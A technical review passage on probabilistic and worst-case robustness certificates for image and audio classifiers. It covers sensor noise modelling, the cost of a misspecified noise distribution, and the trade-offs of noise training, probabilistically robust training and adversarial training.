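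One reported result suggests that some certificates may be false. For digits under combined scaling and brightness changes, the method certified 13.4% of the images at η = 10⁻¹⁰, but only 13.0% kept the correct label on a coarse grid of test settings. If both figures describe the same 500 images, at least two certified digits fail somewhere on the grid. A coarse grid would rarely hit a region with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, unless the failures are at the very edge of the range.

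Class probabilities usually vary smoothly with an angle or a brightness shift, so isolated harmful settings are probably rare. The results are best read as good estimates. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), which applies CC-Cert to compressed networks, likewise warns that an underestimate could lead to false certification.

### A range of settings

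When only the range of a transformation's parameters is known, the certificate must cover every value in that range. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) obtains such certificates by smoothing over the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels.

For brightness, the noise is a single random constant b added to every pixel of a copy. Two brightness shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. An attacker's shift therefore moves all the copies by the same amount along a single axis, and the smoothing theorem applies with the size of the brightness shift in place of Euclidean distance. If b is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.4 and more than 84% of the copies agree, the majority vote stays the same under every shift of up to 0.4. Likewise, moving the striped image by one pixel is a step of length 1 along an axis of shifts, however many pixels it changes.

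Li and colleagues call transformations that combine in this way resolvable. Gaussian blur is another example, because the squared radii of successive blurs add up. Since the strength of a blur cannot be negative, they draw it from an exponential distribution, which lets them certify stronger blurs than a uniform or half-Gaussian distribution would.

Rotation is harder because the software interpolates each time it rotates an image, so rotating by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating by 30° once. Li and colleagues handle this in three steps.

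1. Choose several hundred angles across the range and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Certify each rotated image with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, which gives an ℓ2 radius.
3. Prove that at every angle in between, the rotated image lies within that radius of one of the chosen images. The proof compares images on a finer grid of angles and bounds how fast the pixels can change between grid points.

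The norm ball is useful again because it only has to cover the gap between neighbouring angles. The drawback is that the network must handle noise on every pixel. The rotation classifier was 46.2% accurate on clean ImageNet images, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of the images for all angles within ±30°. For brightness shifts of up to 40%, which need no pixel noise, clean accuracy was 72.2% and certified accuracy was 70.0%.

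### Comparing the two guarantees

CC-Cert's experiments follow TSS's architectures and training procedures, and four of the tests use the same ranges as TSS. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images, with η = 0.0001 for CC-Cert.

| Test | CC-Cert, ordinary training | CC-Cert, trained on transformed images | TSS, every setting in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 16.4% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
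| MNIST, brightness ±50% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.0% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 55.2% | 61.8% | 87.0% |

The weaker guarantee brings almost no gain, because these transformations have only one parameter. As with a linear classifier that relies on a single pixel, errors cannot cancel out. Suppose a prediction holds for every rotation up to 10° and fails beyond that. If the angle is uniformly distributed, allowing a failure probability of η = 0.0001 extends the certified range from 10° to 10.001°, and even η = 0.05 extends it only to 10.5°. Knowing the distribution helps more when extreme values are rare, as with a camera mount that usually stays within a degree of level.

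The main advantage of CC-Cert is that it certifies a network without modifying it, so an operator can run the network once per image. TSS needs a vote for every prediction, with 100,000 copies per image in the brightness experiments. DeepG, an earlier verifier based on linear bounds, gives worst-case certificates for a network that runs once. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within ±10°, but 10.6% within ±30°. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) continues this line of work.

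For combined contrast and brightness changes, CC-Cert certifies 2.4% of digits and TSS certifies 97.6%. Clipping may explain the gap. Halving the contrast and then subtracting 0.5 turns a white stroke into 0, so clipping negative values makes the whole image black. TSS doesn't clip the values, which preserves the digit. Image files cannot store negative brightness, so TSS's figure doesn't apply to them.

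### Changes without a formula

No simple parameter describes snow, frost or changing daylight. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator g on pairs of clean and altered images. It takes a clean image x and a list of numbers z, and outputs an altered image g(z, x). The perturbation set for x contains every output for which z has Euclidean length at most ε. They check that, for each real alteration, some z within this limit closely reproduces it, and that random values of z produce realistic alterations.

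Researchers trained a generator on 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including JPEG compression, and applied randomised smoothing to the generator's latent vector z. At a radius of 3.9, which covers half of the corrupted test images, they certified 39.4% of images. At a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters, they certified none.

These certificates hold only for the generator's images, and a real corrupted photograph is usually close to one of them but not identical. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) similarly uses generated images, taking a vote over synthetic viewpoints of a radar target. In its tests, this method withstood attacks better than Gaussian smoothing did with the same number of network runs.

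### When an attacker knows the pipeline

A preprocessing step stops being random once an attacker can predict or choose it. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%. Its accuracy was 21.0% under random settings and 9.6% when an attack searched for harmful ones. A certificate that covers every setting in a list or range still holds when an attacker picks the setting, but one that assumes settings are drawn from a given distribution does not.

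An attacker who can also edit pixels gains more. Nearest-neighbour resizing that shrinks an image by a factor of four in each direction keeps only one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can replace the entire image the classifier receives by changing about 6% of the original pixels.

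## Sensor and background noise, and the cost of assuming the wrong distribution

Environmental background noise is the last of the three sources that Weng and colleagues named, and the hardest to describe. Rounding error has a known limit, and engineers can list or restrict most preprocessing settings. But the noise in a camera or microphone depends on light, temperature and place, so engineers have to estimate its distribution from measurements. An error in that estimate can have almost no effect on the failure probability or multiply it by a thousand, depending on the error.

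### Camera noise

Photons reach a pixel at random times, and the number of electrons they release follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so brighter pixels have more of this "shot noise". The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on brightness and which most models treat as Gaussian. In the notation of *FBI-Denoiser* (2021), a pixel with clean value x has a total variance of α²x + σ², where α depends on the sensor and its amplification, and σ is the standard deviation of the read noise.

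*High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (Apergis, Bayliss and colleagues, 2025) reports a read noise of 1.57 electrons. With that camera, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 10 varies by about 3.5, or 35%. A single σ therefore describes the noise in a whole image poorly. PROVEN's Gaussian formula allows a different variance for each pixel, but the engineer has to calculate them for every image.

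Read noise is not exactly Gaussian either. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) reports that it has longer tails and, in very low light, a nonzero mean. Apergis and colleagues describe pixels whose values jump at random between a few levels because defects in the sensor trap and release electrons.

Some noise affects many pixels at once. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) includes a row component, which adds the same random value to every pixel in a row, and an error in the black level, the value the sensor records in darkness. The camera subtracts a stored estimate of this level, but the true level varies with exposure time and temperature, so the remaining error shifts the whole image. Low-light software may then amplify that error by a factor of 100 to 200.

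Most classifiers don't receive this raw signal, because the camera's software first interpolates colours, adjusts brightness and compresses the file. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) warns that noise parameters estimated from raw images do not hold after conversion to standard colours. Interpolation also correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. An engineer can avoid modelling the processed noise by adding simulated noise to copies of the raw signal, running the camera's software on each copy and certifying from the resulting samples. Anderson and Sojoudi's method works with any distribution, so it can be used here if the model of the raw noise is accurate.

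### Background sound

A microphone records thousands of values per second, and the background noise in neighbouring values is strongly correlated. No simple formula describes traffic, music and a slamming door, so researchers usually mix recorded noise into clean speech at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. At 15 decibels the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise, and at 30 decibels it has 1,000 times.

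Certificates for speech recognition do not always address this kind of noise. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns transcription into a yes-or-no classification of whether the transcript stays within a set distance of a chosen sentence, so that the smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. The resulting certificate covers worst-case changes to the waveform within an ℓ2 radius, but does not give the probability of failure in a noisy street.

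In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) use recorded noise to certify a system that distinguishes real voices from synthetic ones. They took 300 clips that the system classified correctly, mixed each with random recordings from a public noise collection, and used 6,000 noisy copies per clip to bound the failure probability. The table compares background noise with two other changes, for which they used 20,000 copies. The sampling error is δ = 10⁻⁶ throughout.

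| Change to the recording | Clips certified at η = 0.001 | Clips certified at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 2.5–3 kHz | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Background noise, 15–30 decibels | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Room echo | 8.3% | 11.0% |

The method builds on CC-Cert, which assumes that the quantity it averages has a relative spread C of about 1. Kushnir and colleagues instead estimate C from the samples and refuse a certificate when C is too large for the number of samples. They warn that a low certified share may result from a loose bound as well as from a fragile model. For background noise, the calculated chance of a false bound averaged 18%, far above the permitted level, so some certificates may have been refused only because 6,000 copies were too few.

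The certificates that the method did issue also depend on an approximate confidence interval for C. The formula for the interval assumes Gaussian data, so rare, harmful recordings can make it inaccurate, as they can with CC-Cert. The model had also trained on noise from the same collection, so it could do worse in a new office or factory.

### Measurement noise in control

In a control system, a measurement error changes the next action, which changes the next measurement. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the output of a vision network as the true state plus an error, and uses measured errors to find a limit that the error rarely exceeds, without assuming a family of distributions. If a new error comes from the same source as 99 measured ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the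 100, so it exceeds all the others with probability at most 1%.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses measured errors to bound the crash risk of a simulated car that must detect an obstacle and brake. The method has four steps.

1. Drive towards the obstacle 500 times at 6 metres per second and record in each frame whether the network detects it. This gave 181,000 data points.
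2. Group the frames by distance and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each group. The permitted sampling error is divided among the groups.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the group.
4. Use a model checker to find the lowest and highest crash probabilities that are consistent with all the intervals.

The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate test runs, each starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash probability. The method's range contained this whole interval for every group width tested. The range from an earlier method that used a single estimate for each group never contained the true crash probability.

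The intervals treat the 181,000 frames as independent, but the frames came from only 500 drives, and successive frames of one drive look much alike. The model also assumes that detection depends only on the car's current state. If the network misses the obstacle in one frame, it may well miss it in the next for the same reason. In the simulator, the intervals were wide enough to make up for these errors, but the proof does not cover them.

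Other studies simply assume a noise distribution. *SAVER* (2024) tests a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft, and adds Gaussian noise to each camera pixel. Its 126 simulated runs are enough for a guarantee with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, but the guarantee holds only for that noise.

### What a small error costs

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that the noise distribution assumed by methods such as PROVEN does not always suit real applications. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of assuming the wrong distribution. Suppose an engineer assumes that each pixel of the input to the digit classifier whose 784 weights all equal 1 has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The summed noise then has a standard deviation of 28σ, and η = 0.0001 requires a margin of m = 3.72 × 28σ = 104σ.

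If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the summed noise has a standard deviation of 30.8σ, and the same margin is only 3.38 standard deviations. The failure probability is then Φ(−3.38) = 0.00036.

Now suppose that σ is correct but every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the sum includes a covariance for each of the 784 × 783 ordered pairs:

784σ² + 784 × 783 × 0.01σ² = 8.83 × 784σ².

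The standard deviation is √8.83 = 2.97 times what the engineer assumed, so the margin is only 1.25 standard deviations. The failure probability is 0.105, about a thousand times the certified value.

An error about independence matters more than an error in scale because the variance of the sum in the digit classifier includes 784 variances and 613,872 covariances. A 10% error in σ multiplies the standard deviation of the sum by 1.1 for any number of pixels. A correlation of ρ multiplies it by √(1 + (d − 1)ρ), which grows with the number of inputs d. For a colour image with 224 × 224 pixels and equal weights, a correlation of 0.01 raises the failure probability to 46%, while the 10% scale error raises it to only 0.036%. In the digit classifier, a correlation of 0.00027 raises the failure probability as much as the scale error does.

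Such small correlations are easy to produce. A random black-level error with a standard deviation of 0.1σ gives every pair of pixels a correlation of about 0.01, because 0.1² = 0.01. The table compares several errors for the digit classifier.

| How the true noise differs from the assumed noise | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| No difference | 0.0001 |
| Longer tails (Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom), same σ | just over 0.0001 |
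| σ is 10% larger | 0.00036 |
| Correlation of 0.01 within each row of 28 pixels | 0.0005 |
| Correlation of 0.01 between all pixels | 0.105 |
| Constant shift of 0.1σ in the harmful direction | 0.18 |

Equal weights make the classifier especially sensitive to shared noise. A classifier that relies on one pixel is unaffected by correlation but much more sensitive to long tails. The same Student's t noise raises its failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.0024 because no other pixels average out an extreme value.

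### A general bound, and why it is empty

One bound covers every kind of error in the noise model. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. A changed prediction is an event, so

true failure probability ≤ η + total variation distance.

For the 10% scale error, this distance is 0.94 because the squared length of the noise nearly separates the two distributions. It averages 784σ² under the assumed distribution, with a standard deviation of about 40σ², and 949σ² under the true one. It exceeds 861σ² in 97% of draws from the true distribution but only 3% of draws from the assumed one. The bound therefore allows a failure probability of 0.94, although the actual probability is 0.00036.

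The distance between the two distributions is large whenever a single draw is enough to tell them apart. When each draw has 784 pixels, even a tiny error in σ is detectable. To reduce the distance to 0.0001, the engineer would have to know σ to within six parts in a million, which would take about 16 million calibration frames.

Total variation also ranks the errors in the wrong order. The correlation of 0.01 does far more harm than the scale error but gives a smaller distance, about 0.5. The distance between the two distributions of the margin is a better measure, because the rest of the noise does not affect the prediction. For the scale error this distance is only 0.046, which is still 460 times η.

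A limit on the network's sensitivity, such as a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, gives more useful protection. Suppose the engineer pairs each draw of the assumed noise with a draw of the true noise. If the two draws are at most a Euclidean distance Δ apart and the margin exceeds LΔ under the assumed noise, then the margin is positive under the true noise. Pairs that are further apart count as failures.

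For the 10% scale error, we can pair the noise n with 1.1n. The two are typically 2.8σ apart, and rarely more than 3.1σ. If half of η covers the exceptions, the certificate needs a margin of 7.0 standard deviations instead of 3.7. For the correlation of 0.01, the same method needs about 12 standard deviations, close to the exact requirement of 11. For a neural network, an engineer can combine this method with sampling, which already records the smallest margin. However, L has to be a proven bound, and it may be very loose.

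### Certifying a family of distributions

A distributionally robust certificate covers every distribution in a chosen family. Useful families contain more than the assumed noise distribution, which alone gives an ordinary probabilistic certificate, but not every distribution on a norm ball. Including every distribution gives a worst-case certificate, because some of them always produce the same harmful perturbation.

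One option is to fix the mean and covariance of the noise and allow its distribution to have any shape. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) does this by extending the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues. The certificate bounds the average outcome over the worst share of draws, for example the worst 20%, under the least favourable distribution with that mean and covariance. The bound therefore reflects how badly the network fails as well as how often.

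For a linear classifier, a certificate for the worst share η requires a margin of √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations. This is 2 for η = 0.2 and about 100 for η = 0.0001, where Gaussian noise would require only 3.72. The requirement is so large at small η because the family includes distributions whose draws are nearly always zero but occasionally enormous.

Kishida tested a classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits on random inputs from six distributions. Each distribution had the same mean and covariance as the handwritten sixes in the data set, so the inputs varied much more than noisy copies of one image would. The table gives the results for four of the distributions.

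| Distribution | Classified as "6" | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Gaussian | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

Two distributions with the same mean and covariance can therefore have failure rates of zero and 5.7%. By Kishida's theorem, the values in the last column should not fall below zero. The slightly negative value for Student's t may be due to sampling error, which is large for such a long-tailed distribution.

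Another option is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability. In their experiments, the cost of a move is the squared Euclidean distance. For a loss ℓ, which measures how wrong the network is, and any price γ ≥ 0, they use the bound

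worst average loss within distance ρ ≤ γρ + average of max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²].

The last term describes an attacker who moves each input z₀ to a more harmful input z, with a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find efficiently. A large γ also limits how far the inputs move, so the efficient certificates cover only small to moderate changes. ReLU networks are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation. On their digit network, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images.

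Their certificate bounds the average loss over a population of images, not the failure probability η for one image. The family of distributions it covers includes every attack that moves each image by up to √ρ. When the family is centred on clean images, the certificate is therefore at least as demanding as a bound on the average worst-case loss in ℓ2 balls of that radius. To guard against a wrong noise model, one would centre the family on the noisy images and choose ρ to cover the likely error in the model.

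Even then, the Wasserstein distance is poorly suited to rare failures. Moving one draw in 10,000 by 100σ adds only σ² to the average squared distance, so the family includes distributions that concentrate all the allowed movement in a few harmful draws. For the digit classifier, the smallest family that includes the correlation of 0.01 has ρ = 3.9σ² and also includes distributions that change the prediction in 46% of draws.

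The bound for the whole population includes an extra term to account for the limited size of the training set. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. The bound holds without the term on a fixed set of test images.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to ReLU networks. Averaging a bounded loss over Gaussian noise makes the loss smooth, even if the network has kinks. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the added noise counts towards the distance ρ.

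The next table shows the margin that the linear digit classifier needs for η = 0.0001 under different families. The unit is the standard deviation of the summed noise under the engineer's original assumption.

| Family of distributions | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ | 3.7 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of up to 1.1σ | 4.1 |
| The same, with correlations of up to 0.01 as well | 12 |
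| Any noise with the assumed mean and covariance | 100 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and any correlation | 104 |
| Any noise within a Wasserstein distance of 3.9σ² | about 200 |

An engineer who can show from the physics of the sensor that the noise is close to Gaussian and that correlations stay below 0.01 needs about an eighth of the margin required when only the mean and covariance are known.

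### Drift and repeated exposure

A distribution that was correct during calibration can become wrong later. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares the errors of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway, in bright and dark conditions. Across four combinations of position and heading, counting only confusions among those four, the estimate was right 91% of the time in bright light and 39% in the dark. About three quarters of the errors in the dark involved the same combination, so they would not average out like independent noise. A controller verified with daylight error rates therefore has no guarantee at dusk.

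Slow drift also makes failures cluster. In the digit classifier, a black-level error of 0.1σ in the harmful direction raises the failure probability to 18%, and the same error in the other direction lowers it to almost zero. The error lasts as long as the temperature and camera settings that caused it. An average failure rate of 10% can therefore include long periods with almost no failures and others in which nearly one frame in five fails.

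This matters for systems that process many frames. A camera that takes 30 frames per second, each with an independent failure probability of 0.0001, produces a wrong prediction about every five and a half minutes. Many systems therefore act only when several frames agree. If an accident requires three wrong frames in a row, the average wait for one is about a thousand years with independent noise, but seven seconds with the harmful black-level error.

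Removing a shared error is better than certifying against it. Mohammadi and colleagues train a network to estimate the black-level error from the noisy image, then correct it before any other processing. A certificate for the corrected system still has to cover the remaining error.

### Testing the noise assumption

A camera can be recalibrated after deployment. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) describes the usual procedure. An engineer photographs an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and plots the variance against the mean. The slope of the resulting line is the gain, and pictures taken in darkness give the variance of the read noise. *YOND* (2025) instead estimates the parameters from an ordinary noisy photograph, although Mohammadi and colleagues report that this method performs poorly in low light.

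These procedures measure the scale of the noise. For the digit classifier's 784 pixels, one dark frame is enough to detect a 10% error in σ. Correlation is much harder to detect by comparing two pixels, because even 10,000 frames leave an uncertainty of about 0.01 in the estimate, which is as large as the correlation in question.

Testing the average brightness of the frame is far more sensitive. If the pixels are independent, the average has a standard deviation of σ/28, and a correlation of 0.01 between pixels makes that standard deviation 2.97 times larger. A test on twenty dark frames detects the difference almost every time, with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Many sensors have a strip of covered pixels that stay dark in every frame, so a system can run a similar test during normal operation.

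The frames must cover the conditions in which the camera will work. Twenty frames taken within a second share the same black-level error, so comparing them does not reveal it. Apergis and colleagues recorded their camera's dark level and temperature every 20 minutes for two days, which can reveal slow drift.

An engineer can also point the camera at a still scene and record the classifier's margin. This tests the real noise and the whole processing pipeline without a noise model. If the frames are independent, 92,099 of them without a failure certify η = 0.0001 with δ = 0.0001. Recording them takes 51 minutes at 30 frames per second. Slow drift makes the frames dependent, so the result may not hold at another temperature or in different light.

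The system also needs a safe response when a test fails. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds a run-time guard to a model of TaxiNet, with error rates estimated from 11,108 images. The guard stops the aircraft after a set number of consecutive failed checks, and the analysis includes the probability of such a stop.

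## Training for random noise and training against attackers

The methods described so far certify a network that is already trained, but training strongly affects how much noise the network withstands. Developers can add random noise to the training images, or search for the most harmful perturbation of each image and train on that. Training against attacks also makes a network more stable under random noise, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Training with random noise largely preserves that accuracy but gives the network almost no protection against attacks.

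### What each method minimises

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss ℓ(x, y), which is high when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The methods differ in how they treat a perturbation n. The table shows the quantity each method averages over the training images.

| Training | Quantity for one image |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ(x, y) |
| Noise | E[ℓ(x + n, y)], with n drawn from the noise distribution |
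| Adversarial | the largest ℓ(x + n, y) with ‖n‖ ≤ ε |
| Probabilistically robust | the smallest u for which P[ℓ(x + n, y) > u] ≤ η |

Noise training needs only one random noisy copy of each image per pass through the data. Rare failures hardly affect the average loss. If one noise draw in 10,000 raises the loss from 0 to 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

Adversarial training needs the most harmful perturbation, which is hard to find exactly. Developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that raise the loss and moves the image back into the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. Because the search can miss the worst point, adversarial training does not produce a certificate.

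*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed the last objective as a compromise. It ignores the worst share η of the perturbations and minimises the largest loss among the rest. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the average of this largest loss over all images is the share of images on which noise causes an error with probability above η. A probabilistic certificate uses the same condition, but with the clean prediction in place of the correct label. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of the accuracy loss in adversarial training.

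### Training on the worst draws

The new objective is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average loss over the worst share η of the draws. With 1,000 draws and η = 0.01, the new objective is the 11th largest loss, while CVaR is the average of the ten largest. CVaR is never smaller than the new objective, so a low CVaR guarantees a low value of the new objective. But the algorithm then trains only on the worst draws, which the new objective leaves out.

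CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a single number α:

CVaR = min over α of [α + E[max(0, ℓ(x + n, y) − α)] / η].

This leads to a simple algorithm.

1. Draw several noisy copies of each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise α if more than a share η of the losses reach it, and lower it otherwise. Repeat this a few times with new draws.
3. Change the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which the losses exceed α.

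With η = 1 this is noise training, and as η approaches 0 the objective approaches the worst case. The number of noisy copies of each image limits how close it can get. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses 20 copies per image. The worst 5% of 20 copies is a single copy, so at η = 0.05 and every smaller value the estimated CVaR is the largest of the 20 losses. The worst of 20 random draws is far milder than an attack.

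*It begins with a boundary* (2023) notes that nobody appeared to have proved that the original objective has a best solution for general data. The paper studies a modified version that penalises the size of the decision boundary.

### When the accuracy trade-off disappears

Robey and colleagues proved that, in one setting, making a classifier tolerate random noise barely reduces its accuracy in high dimensions. The classifier is linear and distinguishes two classes whose inputs have Gaussian distributions centred on μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every coordinate. The noise is uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, with ε smaller than ‖μ‖₂.

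An attacker can change the prediction for any image within ε of the decision boundary. Random noise does so with probability above η only if the image is within about

v = εΦ⁻¹(1 − η)/√d

of the boundary. The √d is the same factor that separates random from adversarial noise for any linear classifier. For every fixed η between 0 and 1/2, the lowest possible error rate under noise therefore approaches the lowest clean error rate as d grows, with a gap of order 1/√d. If η = 0, the gap does not shrink.

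Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖₂ = 3, ε = 2 and d = 784. The lowest clean error rate is Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The rate rises to 0.23% if the classifier must also withstand 99% of the noise draws, and to 15.9% if it must withstand every perturbation in the ball.

These three error rates are for the same classifier, which is the best one for all three requirements, so training it against attacks would not reduce its clean accuracy. The requirements lead to different classifiers only when the classes are unequal. If one class makes up 10% of the images in this example, the best classifier against attacks has a clean error rate of 0.29%, while the lowest possible rate is 0.08%.

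The theorem also keeps ε fixed as the dimension grows, so the noise in each pixel shrinks. A camera's noise per pixel does not shrink when the image has more pixels, so ε grows in proportion to √d and v stays the same. The gap then closes only if the classes also move further apart.

A second theorem shows that, for some specially constructed sets of classifiers, a learner needs more training examples to withstand every perturbation than to withstand all but a share η₀ of them. The number grows in proportion to log(1/η₀), so it only doubles when η₀ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

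### The first experiments

Robey and colleagues tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255 in each coordinate. The third column gives the share of test images that the network labels correctly in at least 99% of noise draws.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in 99% of draws | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
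| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method beats the best alternative under noise by 5.65 percentage points and loses almost no clean accuracy, but it offers no protection against the attack. Smaller values of η improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. DALE, an earlier method by Robey and co-workers, has a similar trade-off parameter. Raising it improves accuracy under attack and reduces clean accuracy, according to Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which covers both methods.

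On handwritten digits, with noise of up to 0.3, PGD training produced a network that was much more resistant to attack than the one trained with the probabilistic method, and only slightly less accurate otherwise. Under attack, the PGD-trained network classified 94.45% of the digits correctly, compared with 26.03% for the probabilistic method. Its accuracy was 99.16% on clean digits and 98.34% in the noise test, compared with 99.32% and 98.54%.

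### PRBench: a broader comparison

*PRBench* compares 229 trained models across seven image data sets and ten architectures, from a four-layer convolutional network to a transformer with 307 million parameters. The data sets range from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues test each model on clean images, under several attacks, and under random noise at four sizes. They also compare uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise and record training time.

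They conclude that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random noise, even under random noise. However, their noise scores count only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, so lower clean accuracy does not in itself reduce the scores. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies both correctly and stably.

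The table applies this to ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. "Stable" means the prediction was correct in at least 99 of 100 draws of uniform noise of up to 8/255. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stable, of correct images | Stable, of all images | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% | 3 |
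| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% | 3 |
| Probabilistically robust (CVaR) | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 44.77% | 27 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 44.01% | 160 |

KL-PGD looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, then trains the network to label the perturbed input correctly. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

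The two ways of counting rank the training methods in opposite orders. PGD training beats noise training by three points among correctly classified images but loses by seven points among all images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that Robey and colleagues may be inconsistent in including misclassified images, since a network that stays wrong under noise is not usefully robust. But Robey and colleagues compare noisy predictions with the correct label, so an image that stays wrong already counts as a failure. The score used by Robey and colleagues suits engineers who want to know how many images a system will read reliably, while the *PRBench* score measures only how noise affects predictions that were correct without it.

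CVaR training does worse here than noise training on both counts, and it takes 20 times as long as noise training and twice as long as PGD training. Robey and colleagues had reported that it took considerably less computation than adversarial training. In their experiments, noise training did not improve on ordinary training, so the ranking of CVaR training and noise training depends on implementation details that neither paper explains.

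CVaR training also shows that testing with a single attack can overstate a network's robustness. The network classified 33.45% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Its gradients had probably become less useful to PGD, even though harmful perturbations still existed.

The noise scores are estimates rather than certificates. If noise causes an error on an image 3% of the time, the image still has about a one in five chance of passing the 99% test. Even 100 error-free draws certify only η = 0.088 at a sampling error of δ = 0.0001. Certifying η = 0.01 would take 917 error-free draws per image.

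### Noise larger than in training

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is larger than in training. The next table gives the share of noisy copies that a network classifies correctly under uniform noise of up to 0.12, again multiplied by clean accuracy. Noise training and adversarial training both used perturbations of about 0.03, a quarter of that size.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise of 0.12 |
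|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.85% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Uniform noise | 94.17% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 79.5% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 98.46% | 86.7% |
| ViT-Large | Uniform noise | 98.04% | 89.1% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial (PGD) | 87.85% | 85.6% |

For ResNet-18, PGD training beat uniform-noise training by 13 points but only matched Gaussian-noise training. For ViT-Large, a transformer pretrained on other images, even ordinary training did slightly better than PGD training. But the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack was 43% after PGD training and zero after the other two methods. A pass through the data took 950 seconds with PGD and 82 without.

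An engineer who expects noise of 0.12 would normally train with noise of that size, but these results do not cover that case. They measure how well each network performs when the noise is larger than the engineer assumed.

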